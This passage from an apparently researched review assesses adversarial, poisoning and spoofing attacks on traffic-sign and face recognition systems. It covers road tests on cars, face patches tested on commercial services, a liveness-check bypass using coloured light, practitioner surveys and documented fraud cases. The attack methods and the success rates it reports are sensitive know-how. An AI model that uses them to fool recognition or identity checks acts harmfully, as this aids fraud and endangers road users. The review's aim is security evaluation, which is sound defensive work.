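| DenseNet-169 | 94.7% → 93.3% | 89.0% → 5.8% | 98.3% → 12.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.8% → 93.9% | 88.2% → 5.8% | 98.7% → 8.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.0% → 92.1% | 90.1% → 11.0% | 98.3% → 28.3% |

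The protection was less reliable for small networks and for CelebA. With a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA, the mildest treatment only reduced the stronger attack's success rate from 91.3% to 78.3%. A stronger treatment reduced it to 61.7% but lowered the model's test accuracy from 85.9% to 78.7%.

The treated networks are also very easy to fool. On the ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, Torp and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to about a four-hundredth of one brightness level, which is too little for an ordinary image file to record. The untreated network still identified 96.0% of the altered photographs correctly, but the treated one identified only 11.9%. A company that used this defence would make it harder to extract employees' faces but easier to evade recognition. Someone with the model could already evade recognition easily, since even the untreated network's accuracy was 0%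 at the usual limit of 8/255.

The experiment shows that this treatment makes existing attacks less successful, but it doesn't show that the visible information is gone. The attacks search for a face by following the model's gradients, which may be misleading in a model that reacts so strongly to tiny changes, so a different search might still succeed. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the standard judging network can count a face as a match because of features that people can't see, but can also miss a visible likeness if the reconstruction lacks the features it relies on. If the second error is common, the 5.8% is too low. The distance between FaceNet embeddings of the reconstructions and of the person's real photographs gives some support for the defence. For the ResNet-152, it rose from 0.77 to 1.22, close to the 1.25 for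 the network trained on shuffled names. But FaceNet is also an ordinarily trained network, and it could miss the same likenesses.

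## Tests on commercial systems

Outsiders who test a commercial recognition system do not know what data it was trained on, which architecture it uses or how the rest of the product handles the network's outputs. Their tests are more realistic than benchmark experiments but harder to interpret. When an attack fails, the attacker's data may have been too different from the target's, the surrogate may have relied on different features, or another part of the product may have compensated for the network's mistake.

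### Printed speed signs and a real car

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman International reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. They trained two classifiers on 11,400 images of speed-limit signs from GTSRB, in eight classes. They then altered pictures of speed signs until these classifiers read a different speed, printed the results and drove a car past them. The team reports that the printed signs consistently fooled the car's own recognition system too, though they had expected fewer than 5% to do so.

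The laboratory studies of traffic signs did not include a test like this one, in which the surrogate learns from GTSRB and the target from whatever its maker has collected. The road test shows that public data from another source can be enough against at least one car. But 11,400 images is not a small sample, and the attackers added a lot of variety without taking more photographs, by randomly changing the angle, size and brightness at every step of the calculation so that the altered sign would still work in real viewing conditions. The test therefore can't show whether a few hundred photographs would have been enough.

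### Thirty combinations on four cars

Tests on a single car reveal little about cars in general. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement, using four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the makers, they reveal only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. If Toyota was the brand they left out, the other four account for about 19%.

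Wang and colleagues tried to stop the systems from detecting a sign, rather than make them misread it. They computed stickers with three published methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, all of which had transferred between models in earlier physical tests. None of the methods had public code, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers.

The attacker in these tests could not query the cars and had no images from their makers. For stop signs, the surrogates were two public object detectors trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs. For 25 mph signs, the researchers trained the same two types of detector on ARTS, a collection of American road signs. Both collections count as attacker data on the same subject from another source.

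One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. These five pairings of car and sign, with three methods and two surrogates, gave 30 combinations. Wang and colleagues tested each combination three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

| Car | Sign | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 |
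| 3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 |

The two successful stickers hid the stop sign from car 2 on all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed every time, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between laboratory models, although they generally counted single video frames, which is an easier test. Their figures were also a poor guide to which stickers would work. RP2 transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper but produced one of the two successes. FTE had transferred 89.8% of the time and fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

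With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time would fail every run in one case out of eight. The attack may therefore sometimes work on a few of the 28 combinations where it failed. The average success rate must still have been low, since 84 runs failed in total.

It is harder to say why they failed. The closest comparison is on Car 2, where Wang and colleagues tried the same three methods with both signs. The only successes came from surrogates trained on general photographs, and those trained on a dedicated collection of road signs never succeeded. But the sign changed along with the data, so this doesn't show that general photographs are better. Wang and colleagues could rule out the possibility that the cars had found the signs on a map, because they had put the signs up temporarily on a car-park roof.

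### Why fooling single frames may not be enough

Wang and colleagues suspected that part of the explanation lay outside the recognition network. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Every time, Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as though the sign were still there until they had passed that spot. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. Wang and colleagues call the longer memory spatial memorisation because it ends at a place rather than after a fixed time.

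With this memory, the car needs to detect the sign only once. Suppose the car approaches from distance d at speed v and needs time t to detect and store a sign. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) stretches in which it could do so. If the sticker hides the sign in stretch j with probability pⱼ, and the stretches are independent, the chance of hiding it from the whole system is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ.

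A sticker that works 80% of the time in each of five stretches hides the sign on only 33% of approaches. Somebody who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has the opposite advantage, because one false detection is enough. If qⱼ is the chance of a false detection in stretch j, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₘ).

With only a 20% chance in each of five stretches, a fake sign succeeds on 67% of approaches.

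Most earlier studies averaged the success rate over frames, which hides this difference. Wang and colleagues printed the three stickers, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and calculated both the average over frames and the product over a whole approach. They did this for the model each sticker was made for and for six other public models. They averaged the whole-approach figures over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and detection times of up to a second.

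| Method | Own model, frames | Own model, whole approach | Other models, frames | Other models, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

On its own model, RP2 hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. One weak stretch like this is enough to bring the product of the rates close to zero. It also explains the odd result that RP2 and FTE do better over a whole approach on unfamiliar models than on their own. The calculation is rough because it treats neighbouring stretches as independent. A sticker that hides the sign at ten metres will probably also hide it at nine, so the true rates may be higher than the products.

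The tests may also understate how well the same stickers would work on a road, because the driving in the car park was slow. If a car needs one second to store a sign, the last 30 metres contain about 13 one-second stretches at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. A sticker that works 80% of the time in each stretch would work in every stretch on about 5% of approaches at the lower speed and 60% at the higher one.

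Spatial memorisation can't explain all the failed attacks, though. Car 1 did not memorise signs and still resisted all six attacks, while the only car the stickers fooled did memorise them. For cars 3 and 4, the tests can't establish whether memorisation stopped the attacks or whether the stickers would have failed on every frame anyway, because of the surrogate's data or the unknown model. More photographs of road signs would not have revealed the memorisation to the attacker, because it shows only when someone drives the car past a sign.

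A different rule applies to stickers that change a sign's meaning, like those in the 2019 test. Such a sticker has to work only from far away if the car keeps its first reading, and only from close up if later readings replace earlier ones. Wang and colleagues did not settle whether these cars keep the first reading or replace it.

### Face patches made on public models

Several companies sell services that compare two photographs of faces and return a similarity score, so researchers can test these services far more cheaply than they can test cars. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *SAP-DIFF*, computed mask-like patches that, when added digitally to a photograph of one person, make it match another person. The attacker has one picture of each person and improves the patch by repeatedly querying the target system for its embeddings. The attack succeeded between 93% and 98% of the time against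 three public networks.

Commercial services return a score, not an embedding, so the researchers couldn't use the method to query them in this way. Instead, the researchers made patches using public networks and tested those patches on three services.

| Service | Patches made on FaceNet | Patches made on FaceNet, ArcFace and CosFace together |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Aliyun | 0% | 5.5% |
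| iFLYTEK | 6% | 19.5% |

The attacker needed the same photographs for both columns, and neither required a sample resembling the services' training data. The first patches therefore failed on Face++ mainly because of the surrogate. *SAP-DIFF* suggests that Face++ uses an architecture similar to one of the added networks, which is plausible but untested. The cause on Aliyun is less clear. Its network may differ from all three surrogates, or the service may prepare photographs differently or require a higher score to declare a match. The results don't include the services' decision thresholds, so a reader can't tell these explanations apart.

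Impersonating a chosen person is also harder than avoiding recognition, which was the only goal of the ten-photograph attack on Clarifai's celebrity service.

### A similarity score is not a success rate

Other researchers report results that look much better on two of the same services. Wang, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Adv-CPG*, generate portraits that look like the user to human viewers but match somebody else in a face recognition system. They present this as a way to protect people from tracking. The method uses the user's photograph, a photograph of the other person and public models. On 200 photographs from two public collections, Face++ gave the portraits an average confidence score of about 77.5 out of 100, and Aliyun gave them about 63.0.

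These averages do not show how many portraits reached the service's threshold for a match. If the threshold were 80, an average of 77.5 could mean that every portrait scored 77.5 and none matched, or that nearly 97% scored exactly 80 and the rest scored 0. So the average of 63.0 on Aliyun doesn't contradict the success rates of 0% and 5.5% for patches, since a portrait could score 63 and still fail. The two attacks also change the picture in very different ways.

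The choice of threshold also affects tests on public networks. *Adv-CPG* reports an average success rate of 79.65% on four of them, with thresholds that should let only 1% of strangers match. But unaltered photographs also counted as successes 5.38% of the time on average, and 13.27% of the time for one network and dataset, so either the thresholds or the way the test used them was wrong.

### How the photograph reaches the network

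Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) found a likely reason in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*. They studied perturbations that people can add to their photographs before posting them, so that face recognition systems will not match them. Someone who does this is in the position of an attacker who wants to avoid recognition and has their own photograph and some public networks, but no sample of the service's training data.

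A deployed system normally finds the face, locates five landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, rotates and scales the face to fit a standard template, and crops it. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined the evaluations of 13 methods published from 2021 to 2026. Only the evaluation of the oldest method used photographs prepared this way. The other evaluations they could check used either the whole picture or a box around the face, shrunk to the network's input size.

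They then took protected photographs and scored the same files both ways, without recomputing the perturbations. A success means that the network no longer matches the photograph with the original. "Standard" is a common transfer attack called MI-FGSM. "Face-weighted" is their earlier method, which puts most of the change on the face. The surrogates came only from the four older networks, not the three newer ones, and the target was left out each time.

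| Perturbation | Four older networks, whole photograph | Four older networks, aligned face | Three newer networks, whole photograph | Three newer networks, aligned face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.8% | 24.4% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Face-weighted | 92.9% | 86.0% | 75.5% | 35.1% |

Cropping off the edges accounts for little of this loss, at most 4.7 percentage points on the older networks. Most of it comes from resampling, but for a different reason in each attack. Shrinking a photograph to 112 by 112 pixels means reading its colours at particular points, and the standard attack had fitted its fine pattern to those points. When Parlayıcı and colleagues moved the points by half a pixel of the small image, the attack's success rate fell by as much as 55.5 points. The same shift lowered the face-weighted perturbation's success rate by at most 3.5 points, because its patterns are mostly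 smoother. The change of scale weakened it instead, since alignment made the face about 1.28 times as large as in the shrunken whole photograph.

Success rates can disguise the size of such an effect, because an attack that already succeeds almost always or almost never has little room to change. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also compared the similarities directly. If c_w is the cosine similarity between the protected and original photographs when the network sees the whole picture, and c_a the similarity when it sees the aligned face, the difference is

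Δ = c_w − c_a.

A negative Δ means that the person remains easier to recognise after alignment than the usual test indicates. The formula does not use a threshold. For the standard attack, Δ averaged −0.109 on the older networks and −0.239 on the newer ones, so the usual test had a larger error on the newer networks.

The loss is largely avoidable. When the researchers included the alignment step as they calculated the perturbation, success on aligned faces rose to 74.6% for the standard attack and 98.2% for the face-weighted one, still on the older networks. The photographs and surrogates had not changed, so image preparation had caused most of the loss.

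For the attacker's sample to have the same distribution as the training data, its faces must be cropped the same way, and cropping clearly matters here. The only method in the survey that aligned faces in its own tests had a success rate of 17.8% on whole photographs and 42.9% on aligned ones, so the usual test would have made it look much less effective than it is. But the attacker doesn't need a sample to learn how the faces are cropped, because the standard template is public.

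### Thresholds borrowed from another test

Ten of the 13 methods, including *Adv-CPG*, used the same four thresholds, one for each network. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced these to code from 2021. On aligned faces, the thresholds let 0.8% to 2.0% of strangers match, close to the intended 1%. On whole photographs, they let 2.3% to 5.4% match. Whole photographs of different people tend to share framing and background, which makes their embeddings more alike, so the thresholds for them should be higher.

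A threshold that is too low makes it harder to avoid recognition and easier to impersonate someone, so tests that use one understate the success of evasion and overstate the success of impersonation. Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two published impersonation methods, AMT-GAN and DiffAM, with corrected thresholds. On whole photographs, AMT-GAN's success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%.

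The DiffAM figure needs some caution, because the original paper reports 75.79% and the new runs never came near that. Alignment also did not reduce the success of either impersonation method once the thresholds were set correctly. The evidence that aligning faces undoes a perturbation therefore applies only to people who want to avoid recognition.

### The same photographs on Face++ and Amazon

Parlayıcı and colleagues also sent about 100 protected photographs to two commercial services, Face++ and Amazon Rekognition. For Face++, they set the threshold so that 1% of 300 pairs of strangers would match. For Amazon, the table uses the company's documented threshold of 80. The laboratory figures are for one public network that was not among the surrogates.

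| Perturbation | Laboratory, whole photograph | Laboratory, aligned face | Face++ | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| Standard, computed with alignment | 76.0% | 65.0% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| Face-weighted | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 18.0% |
| Face-weighted, computed with alignment | 99.0% | 99.0% | 88.9% | 74.0% |

The usual laboratory test overstated the protection on both services in every row. The test with aligned faces predicted the Face++ results with an average error of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 31.7 for the usual test. For Amazon, its average error was still 23.8 points.

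The gap between laboratory and commercial figures has at least two possible causes, the preparation of the photograph and the unknown network, and Parlayıcı and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't separate them. Comparing rows within one service is more informative. On Face++, including alignment in the calculation raised the standard attack's success rate by 43.4 percentage points with the same photographs and unknown network. Poor image preparation must therefore have caused a large part of the original failure. The remaining failures, such as the 46% of photographs that Amazon still matched in the second row, could be due to the network, its training data or the threshold.

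The success rate against Amazon's system also depends heavily on the threshold. None of the 300 pairs of strangers scored above 10, so any threshold from 10 to 90 is consistent with a false-match rate of 1% or less. Raising the threshold from 10 to 90 increases the success rate of the standard attack with alignment from 9% to 65% on the same photographs. These photographs scored 63 on average, well below the score Amazon documents as a match. Pairs of strangers averaged less than 1, so the photographs still looked far more like the right person than a stranger would.

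The commercial figures are imprecise because they come from only 99 or 100 photographs. For example, the 95% interval for the 13.1% on Face++ runs from 7.1% to 20.2%. The loss from alignment also depends on details of the attack. When the researchers regenerated the standard perturbations with each surrogate's proper image settings, the share of protection lost on the older networks fell from 56% to 36%. One of those networks, MobileFace, often showed the opposite effect on similarity, which the researchers could only partly explain.

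Most of these tests compare a protected photograph with its original, whereas a real database would hold other photographs of the person. In a laboratory check with other photographs, alignment still lowered the standard attack's success rate by 27.5 percentage points, compared with 37.5 when the reference was the original.

### Coloured light on a printed photograph

An attacker can impersonate an enrolled person without interfering with the face recognition network, by holding up a printed photograph that the network should match correctly. Many systems therefore have a liveness or anti-spoofing check meant to distinguish a living face from a picture or screen.

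Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, got past an anti-spoofing check by shining coloured light on a printed photograph. They built a complete pipeline with an anti-spoofing model, an image-quality test and a face matcher. All three were public models, so the system was realistic but not a commercial product. In the physical tests, more than 96% of the lit photographs fooled the anti-spoofing model and 88% passed the whole pipeline.

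The attacker needs a photograph of the victim, but no surrogate model and no sample of the training data. They query the system to find a suitable colour, and see only whether it classifies the picture as a live face, with no confidence score. The search is manageable because a colour has only three values, for red, green and blue. In a digital simulation against the anti-spoofing model alone, the search took 34 queries on average. Finding a colour that also preserved image quality and kept working under changes in angle, brightness and blur took about 24,000.

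An attacker could not make 24,000 attempts at a guarded door. Cao and colleagues reply that some colours work for many photographs, so one attacker could pass them on to others. Somebody would still have to practise on the same system or a similar one first. The simulations also favour the attacker, because the test pictures came from Replay-Attack, a collection of videos of 50 people that Cao and colleagues also divided into training and test sets for their anti-spoofing model. The simulated success rates may therefore not hold for unfamiliar cameras.

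The face matcher worked correctly in these attacks, because the photograph did show the enrolled person. The liveness check failed, and a better sample of the matcher's training faces would have made no difference. Fraudsters have also bypassed such checks without using light, by injecting video into the system in place of the camera's picture.

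## Surveys and case reports on what attackers can obtain

Researchers who test commercial systems can use whatever photographs and models they like, so their results don't show what a real attacker would have. The evidence on what attackers can obtain comes mainly from two surveys of people who build AI systems and from a public catalogue of attacks.

### How often outsiders can reach the data

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. They looked for people who worked directly with models or data, recruited them through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and did not pay them. About half had models in production, and 9.2% worked for car makers or their suppliers.

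The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions. Participants with several projects picked one and stated whether its training data, model and outputs were accessible to third parties, under access control or not accessible. They also estimated how many queries an outsider could send and how much of the training data came from public sources. The table's rows don't add up to 100% because some participants skipped questions.

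| Part of the system | Outsiders have access | Outsiders have no access |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Queries to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Model outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

The most common arrangement (32.8%) let outsiders send queries and see the outputs but kept the data and the model private. Outsiders had no access in 25.1% of cases and full access in 1.8%.

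The 6.6% with accessible training data is 18 people. If the participants were a random sample, the true share would probably be between 4% and 10%. The 71.6% seems to include data "under access control", which some clients, contractors or employees can see. That 71.6% is 194 people, but when Grosse and colleagues break down the inaccessible datasets, their percentages fit a group of 121. The other 73 people, or 27% of the sample, may therefore have data that some outsiders can access with permission.

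These figures apply only to an attacker who wants the training records themselves. The questionnaire had no question about whether an outsider could collect similar data elsewhere, which matters more for most attacks.

### Public sources and shared starting points

The answers about public sources give some indirect evidence of what attackers can obtain. Among participants with inaccessible training data, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% took 1% or more of their data from public sources, and 17% took more than half. When developers used public data, an attacker may be able to collect similar material from the same websites, even though the finished dataset is closed. The attacker would have to guess which sites the developer used and how the developer selected and labelled the images.

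Companies with more AI experience tended to use less public data, although the correlation was weak (−0.24). Practitioners' knowledge of security was not measurably related to how much access they gave outsiders.

Of the participants, 48.1% adapted models that somebody else had trained, and only 24.3% used no such models. This may help attackers more than access to photographs would, as *FACESEC* suggested for face recognition. But the survey did not ask whether these models were free downloads or came from a private supplier, and an attacker can easily copy only the free downloads.

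### Where published attacks assume too much

Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with published attacks and concluded that all six types they examined are possible in practice, but that researchers often overestimate what attackers can do. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few participants had that much data from public sources. About 30% used none, 20% used less than a tenth, and 18% used more than half or didn't know. A backdoor attacker also needs access to both the training data and the inputs, and only 4.7% of participants allowed outsiders to access both.

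This comparison assumes an attacker could alter all public data, which overstates an attacker's reach because nobody controls every website a developer uses. However, some attacks need to alter much less than 10% of the training data. *Narcissus* altered 0.05% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so even a developer who takes 1% of their images from the internet could be exposed.

The mismatch is similar for queries. About 37% of participants allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and 16% set no limit. Only 13% fell between the last two groups, in the range most published attacks use. The traffic-sign attack by Papernot and colleagues needed the target to label 32,000 or 64,000 images, and between 17% and 24% of the participants' systems would have allowed that many queries.

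Attacks that need no queries avoid this limit, but the attacker must still present the altered image to the model. This is unusually easy with road signs, because a car's camera captures whatever stands beside the road. Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on whether attacks transfer between models trained on different datasets, since an attacker with neither the victim's data nor its outputs faces that situation.

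### What the surveys could miss

Participants could report only the access they knew about, so an undiscovered leak would count as no access. They could choose their favourite project, and the questionnaire allowed educated guesses about query limits and data sources. The sample also leans towards Europe, North America and English speakers, and it is more than three years old.

The figures may not fit road signs or faces well. Just over half of the participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 features, fewer than a small colour image has, so many of the systems were probably not image classifiers. Grosse and colleagues also did not test whether access varied by industry. A car maker might guard its images more closely than the average participant, and a start-up that trains on web photographs might guard its images less closely.

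In an earlier survey, reported in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners about actual attacks. About 17% said that someone or something had got around their AI systems, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of these were evasion and two were poisoning. In two of the evasion cases, autonomous vehicles misread images and planned dangerous paths, but the participants doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose.

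In one of the poisoning cases, people hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. They did not need a sample resembling the data because the developer had given them the real records.

Participants who thought poisoning or evasion was irrelevant to them most often said this was because outsiders couldn't reach their data. For evasion, that is reassuring only if the developer controls the inputs, which a hospital might do with its scans but a car maker does not do with road signs.

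### Red-team exercises on face recognition

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The July 2026 version has 68 cases. MITRE classifies about a quarter as incidents and the rest as exercises, in which researchers or security teams attack a system to find its weaknesses. Several cases involve faces, but none involve road signs.

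The exercise closest to the published experiments took place in 2020, when a MITRE team attacked a commercial face identification service. Using a valid account, the team queried the service to find out which people it could identify. The team then gathered open-source data that it considered representative, trained a surrogate model on that data and used the model to design a printed patch. With the patch in view, the service returned an incorrect identity chosen by the team.

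This attack did need data resembling the training data, and public data from another source was close enough. The queries also solved a problem specific to faces, that outsiders often don't know who is in the system. MITRE does not record how many images the team used or how often the patch worked, so we can't tell from this case whether a few hundred images would have been enough.

In 2021, researchers found 54 Android apps, some of them for face authentication, in which an attacker could plant a backdoor. The apps contained the models, so the researchers could extract and alter them directly. The only data they needed were a general image collection such as ImageNet and several photographs of the object that would act as the trigger.

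In November 2025 MITRE added an exercise dated 2024 on the remote identity checks that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges use for new customers. A team at iProov, a company that sells biometric checks, started with a person's identity details and high-quality pictures of their face. The team used face-swapping software to make live video of that person and fed it to the app in place of the camera feed. The video passed both the face match and the liveness check. According to SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025), the team worked in a test environment.

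iProov has a commercial interest in showing that such checks can fail, and MITRE's record gives no success rate. The team needed pictures of one person and no sample resembling the recogniser's training data. It did rely on face-swapping software that other people had developed.

### Crimes against identity checks

The best-known crime in the catalogue is a tax fraud in Shanghai. Starting in 2018, two people bought identity details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market. They used software to turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, which they substituted for the phone's camera input. The tax office's system accepted them as the people in the photographs, and they used the accounts to send fake invoices worth $77 million.

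A fact sheet from MITRE (2023) puts the losses at over $77 million and calls the case an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system. That description could mislead a reader who knows the research, because the fraudsters did not use an adversarial example. Their videos showed the right faces, so a match was the correct result. Photographs of other people would have been useless to them, however similar to the training data.

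A fraud in California also required no face photographs other than the attacker's own. Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million. He obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. The identity service correctly found that the selfie and the licence photograph showed the same man.

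Other criminals can buy ready-made tools. MITRE lists one called ProKYC, whose sellers offer fake identity documents and matching selfie videos for opening accounts. The tool can supply the face for both, so the buyer doesn't need a picture of an existing customer.

The criminal case in MITRE's catalogue closest to an adversarial image comes from phishing. In 2022 a security company found fake login pages with blurred, cropped, stretched or restyled versions of well-known logos. The changes got past a classifier that looked for copies of real brands, although other parts of the detection system still caught the pages. The criminals seem to have made these edits by hand, and they only needed to know what the logos looked like. Someone attacking a road-sign classifier likewise knows what the signs look like. In experiments by Alecci and colleagues, crude edits also beat calculated ones surprisingly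 often.

MITRE grades the collection of public datasets as "demonstrated" rather than "realized", which suggests that it knows of exercises that used this technique but no crimes. This is weak evidence that criminals don't use such data. Companies and researchers choose which cases to report, and successful attackers have good reason to keep quiet. An attack on a road sign might go unrecognised, since a misread sign looks like an ordinary fault. Still, fraudsters who can pass a face check with bought photographs have little reason to train a surrogate model.

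### Leaks, public datasets and withdrawn ones

Ordinary security mistakes sometimes give attackers access to private data. In 2020 a researcher found that anyone could register an account on the private code repository of Clearview AI, a company that searches public photographs for matching faces. The repository contained keys to cloud storage that held 70,000 video samples. According to MITRE, an attacker with access to the training data could cause any misclassification they wanted in the deployed model.

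That seems too strong, because MITRE doesn't establish that the videos were used to train the recogniser, and reading the training records is different from altering them. *FACESEC* found that having the exact training photographs helps an attacker only slightly more than having similar ones. Keys that allowed someone to change the stored files would have been more dangerous than the videos.

Attackers can sometimes obtain the model too. Trend Micro, a security company, found over 8,000 misconfigured stores of private software online, about 70% of which allowed strangers to make changes. The stores contained 1,453 different AI models, including some for face recognition. An attacker who finds such a model may need only a few dozen ordinary photographs, as in the white-box attacks that worked with 64 images or fewer. In another exercise, Microsoft's security team used a valid account to enter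 the network of one of the company's own services and copied both the model and its training data, so an attacker with the same access would not need a similar sample.

Many developers also train on public datasets, which anyone can download. Some of the largest are lists of web addresses instead of image files, so the pictures can change after the list is published. In a study included in MITRE's catalogue, researchers examined ten such datasets and found that they could replace some of the images by buying expired web domains. Altering as little as 0.01% of a dataset was enough for a successful attack. Changes to the images hinder an attacker who only wants to copy the training data, because downloading them years later gives a slightly different collection from the one the developer used.

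Withdrawing a dataset leaves existing copies in circulation. In 2019, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of public figures, but researchers continued to share edited versions. Withdrawal is therefore better at stopping new developers from using a dataset openly than at keeping it from an attacker who knows where to look.

### Matching the photographs and the processing

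Traffic signs are easy to collect because they are designed to be recognisable. A 1968 international convention standardises their shapes and colours across much of Europe, and national governments publish the exact designs. An attacker can photograph the signs without needing permission, but will find it harder to match what the manufacturer did with its own photographs.

| What the attacker has to match | Traffic signs | Face recognition |
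|---|---|---|
| The list of classes | Mostly public, though a system may ignore some signs | Often private, though queries may reveal it |
| Examples of each class | On the street | Online for public figures, harder to find for other people |
| Camera and conditions | Private, but anyone can buy the car with its camera | Varied phones for remote checks, private cameras at doors and borders |
| Cropping | Private | Often a public template |
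| Labels | Private rules, but easy to approximate | Names, which strangers may not know |
| Class frequencies | Private, roughly observable by driving | Private |
| Enrolled photographs | None | Private |

An attacker could match the camera by buying the car and driving it past some signs, but the car may not store the pictures, and the attacker still wouldn't know how its software crops each sign before classifying it. Backdoors seem to need a closer match than adversarial examples do, so these obstacles probably matter more for them.

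An attacker may be able to process face images the same way a recognition system does but lack photographs of the people it was trained on. An attacker targeting one of a company's employees might find a picture on social media, probably taken in different light and from a different angle than the company's own photograph. That picture may be enough for evasion or impersonation, but not for copying a closed-set classifier of all the employees.

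### Recognisers trained on synthetic faces

Some developers now train face recognisers on synthetic faces from a generator such as a diffusion model, partly to avoid using photographs of real people. If the generator is public, an attacker can run it to draw new faces from the same distribution as the training data. These faces match that distribution more closely than photographs could. The attacker can generate as many as they want, and the faces come with labels because the generator makes several pictures of each invented person.

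The attacker first has to find out which synthetic dataset the developer used. *Have I Seen You?* tested a way to do this with access only to a recogniser's embeddings. Training pushes the embeddings of different people apart, and this should work best for the people in the training data. The test takes pictures of 500 people from a candidate dataset, averages their embeddings to find a centre c, and then measures how close 500 other people from the same dataset lie to it:

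x = (1/500) Σ cos(f(j), c),

where f(j) is the embedding of person j. The dataset with an unusually low x is probably the one that trained the network. To judge what counts as unusual, the test compares x with the values for all the other candidates:

z = 0.6745 (x − m) / MAD,

where m is the median of the other values and MAD is their median distance from m.

The researchers trained 11 recognisers, each on a different synthetic dataset, then scored those 11 datasets and seven real ones as candidates for each recogniser's training data. The correct dataset had by far the lowest score every time. Testing 18 candidates takes about 18,000 pictures, so the method would work only on a system that allows many queries. The commercial services in the face-patch and photo-protection tests also returned similarity scores instead of embeddings.

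The perfect result comes from favourable conditions. All 11 networks had the same architecture, each learned from a single dataset, and the right answer was always among the candidates. The training data would be harder to identify if a developer mixed several datasets, added real photographs or filtered the generated faces. The experiment also doesn't show how many deployed systems learn from synthetic faces alone.

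The researchers then tried to identify the real photographs used to train each generator, and succeeded in 6 of 11 cases. An attacker who always guessed FFHQ, the collection of Flickr portraits, would have done slightly better, because it was among the sources for 7 of the 11 generators. An attacker who knows which synthetic dataset the developer used can also often find the source in that dataset's documentation.

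Synthetic training data therefore protects the people whose photographs a developer would otherwise have used, but it may give attackers a perfect sample for training surrogate models. It doesn't help attackers with the people enrolled in the system, who are real and mostly absent from the generator's training data.

### How realistic each assumption is

Attackers will rarely hold the training images of a car maker's sign classifier. The survey's 6.6% is an average over many industries, and a manufacturer has little reason to publish its images. The exceptions are contractors who label the data, intruders, and anyone attacking a classifier trained on a public collection such as GTSRB. In face recognition, attackers are much more likely to hold images used to train the network than the photographs enrolled in the system. Developers trained many networks on public collections that an attacker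 can download, sometimes even after the collections have been withdrawn, while enrolled photographs normally stay private unless somebody leaks them.

The assumption that attackers hold fresh records from the training distribution is the hardest to justify, although experimenters make it most often. For traffic signs, an attacker would have to reproduce the manufacturer's camera, roads, cropping and labelling, and no documented case shows anyone doing so. Matching the distribution is no easier for faces if the training photographs are private, except perhaps for passport-style pictures with a fixed format. If the training data came from a public generator, an attacker can produce fresh records from exactly the same distribution. But if the developer used a published synthetic dataset, the attacker can usually download the training records too. The assumption therefore fits best when the generator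 is public but the developer's output from it is private.

In both domains, an attacker can realistically obtain data on the same subject from another source. An attacker can photograph several hundred signs in a few days or download a public set, and can label them without specialist knowledge. Photos of strangers' faces are just as easy to find, and open-source data was enough for MITRE's team to attack the commercial service. A defender should assume that any determined attacker can get this kind of data.

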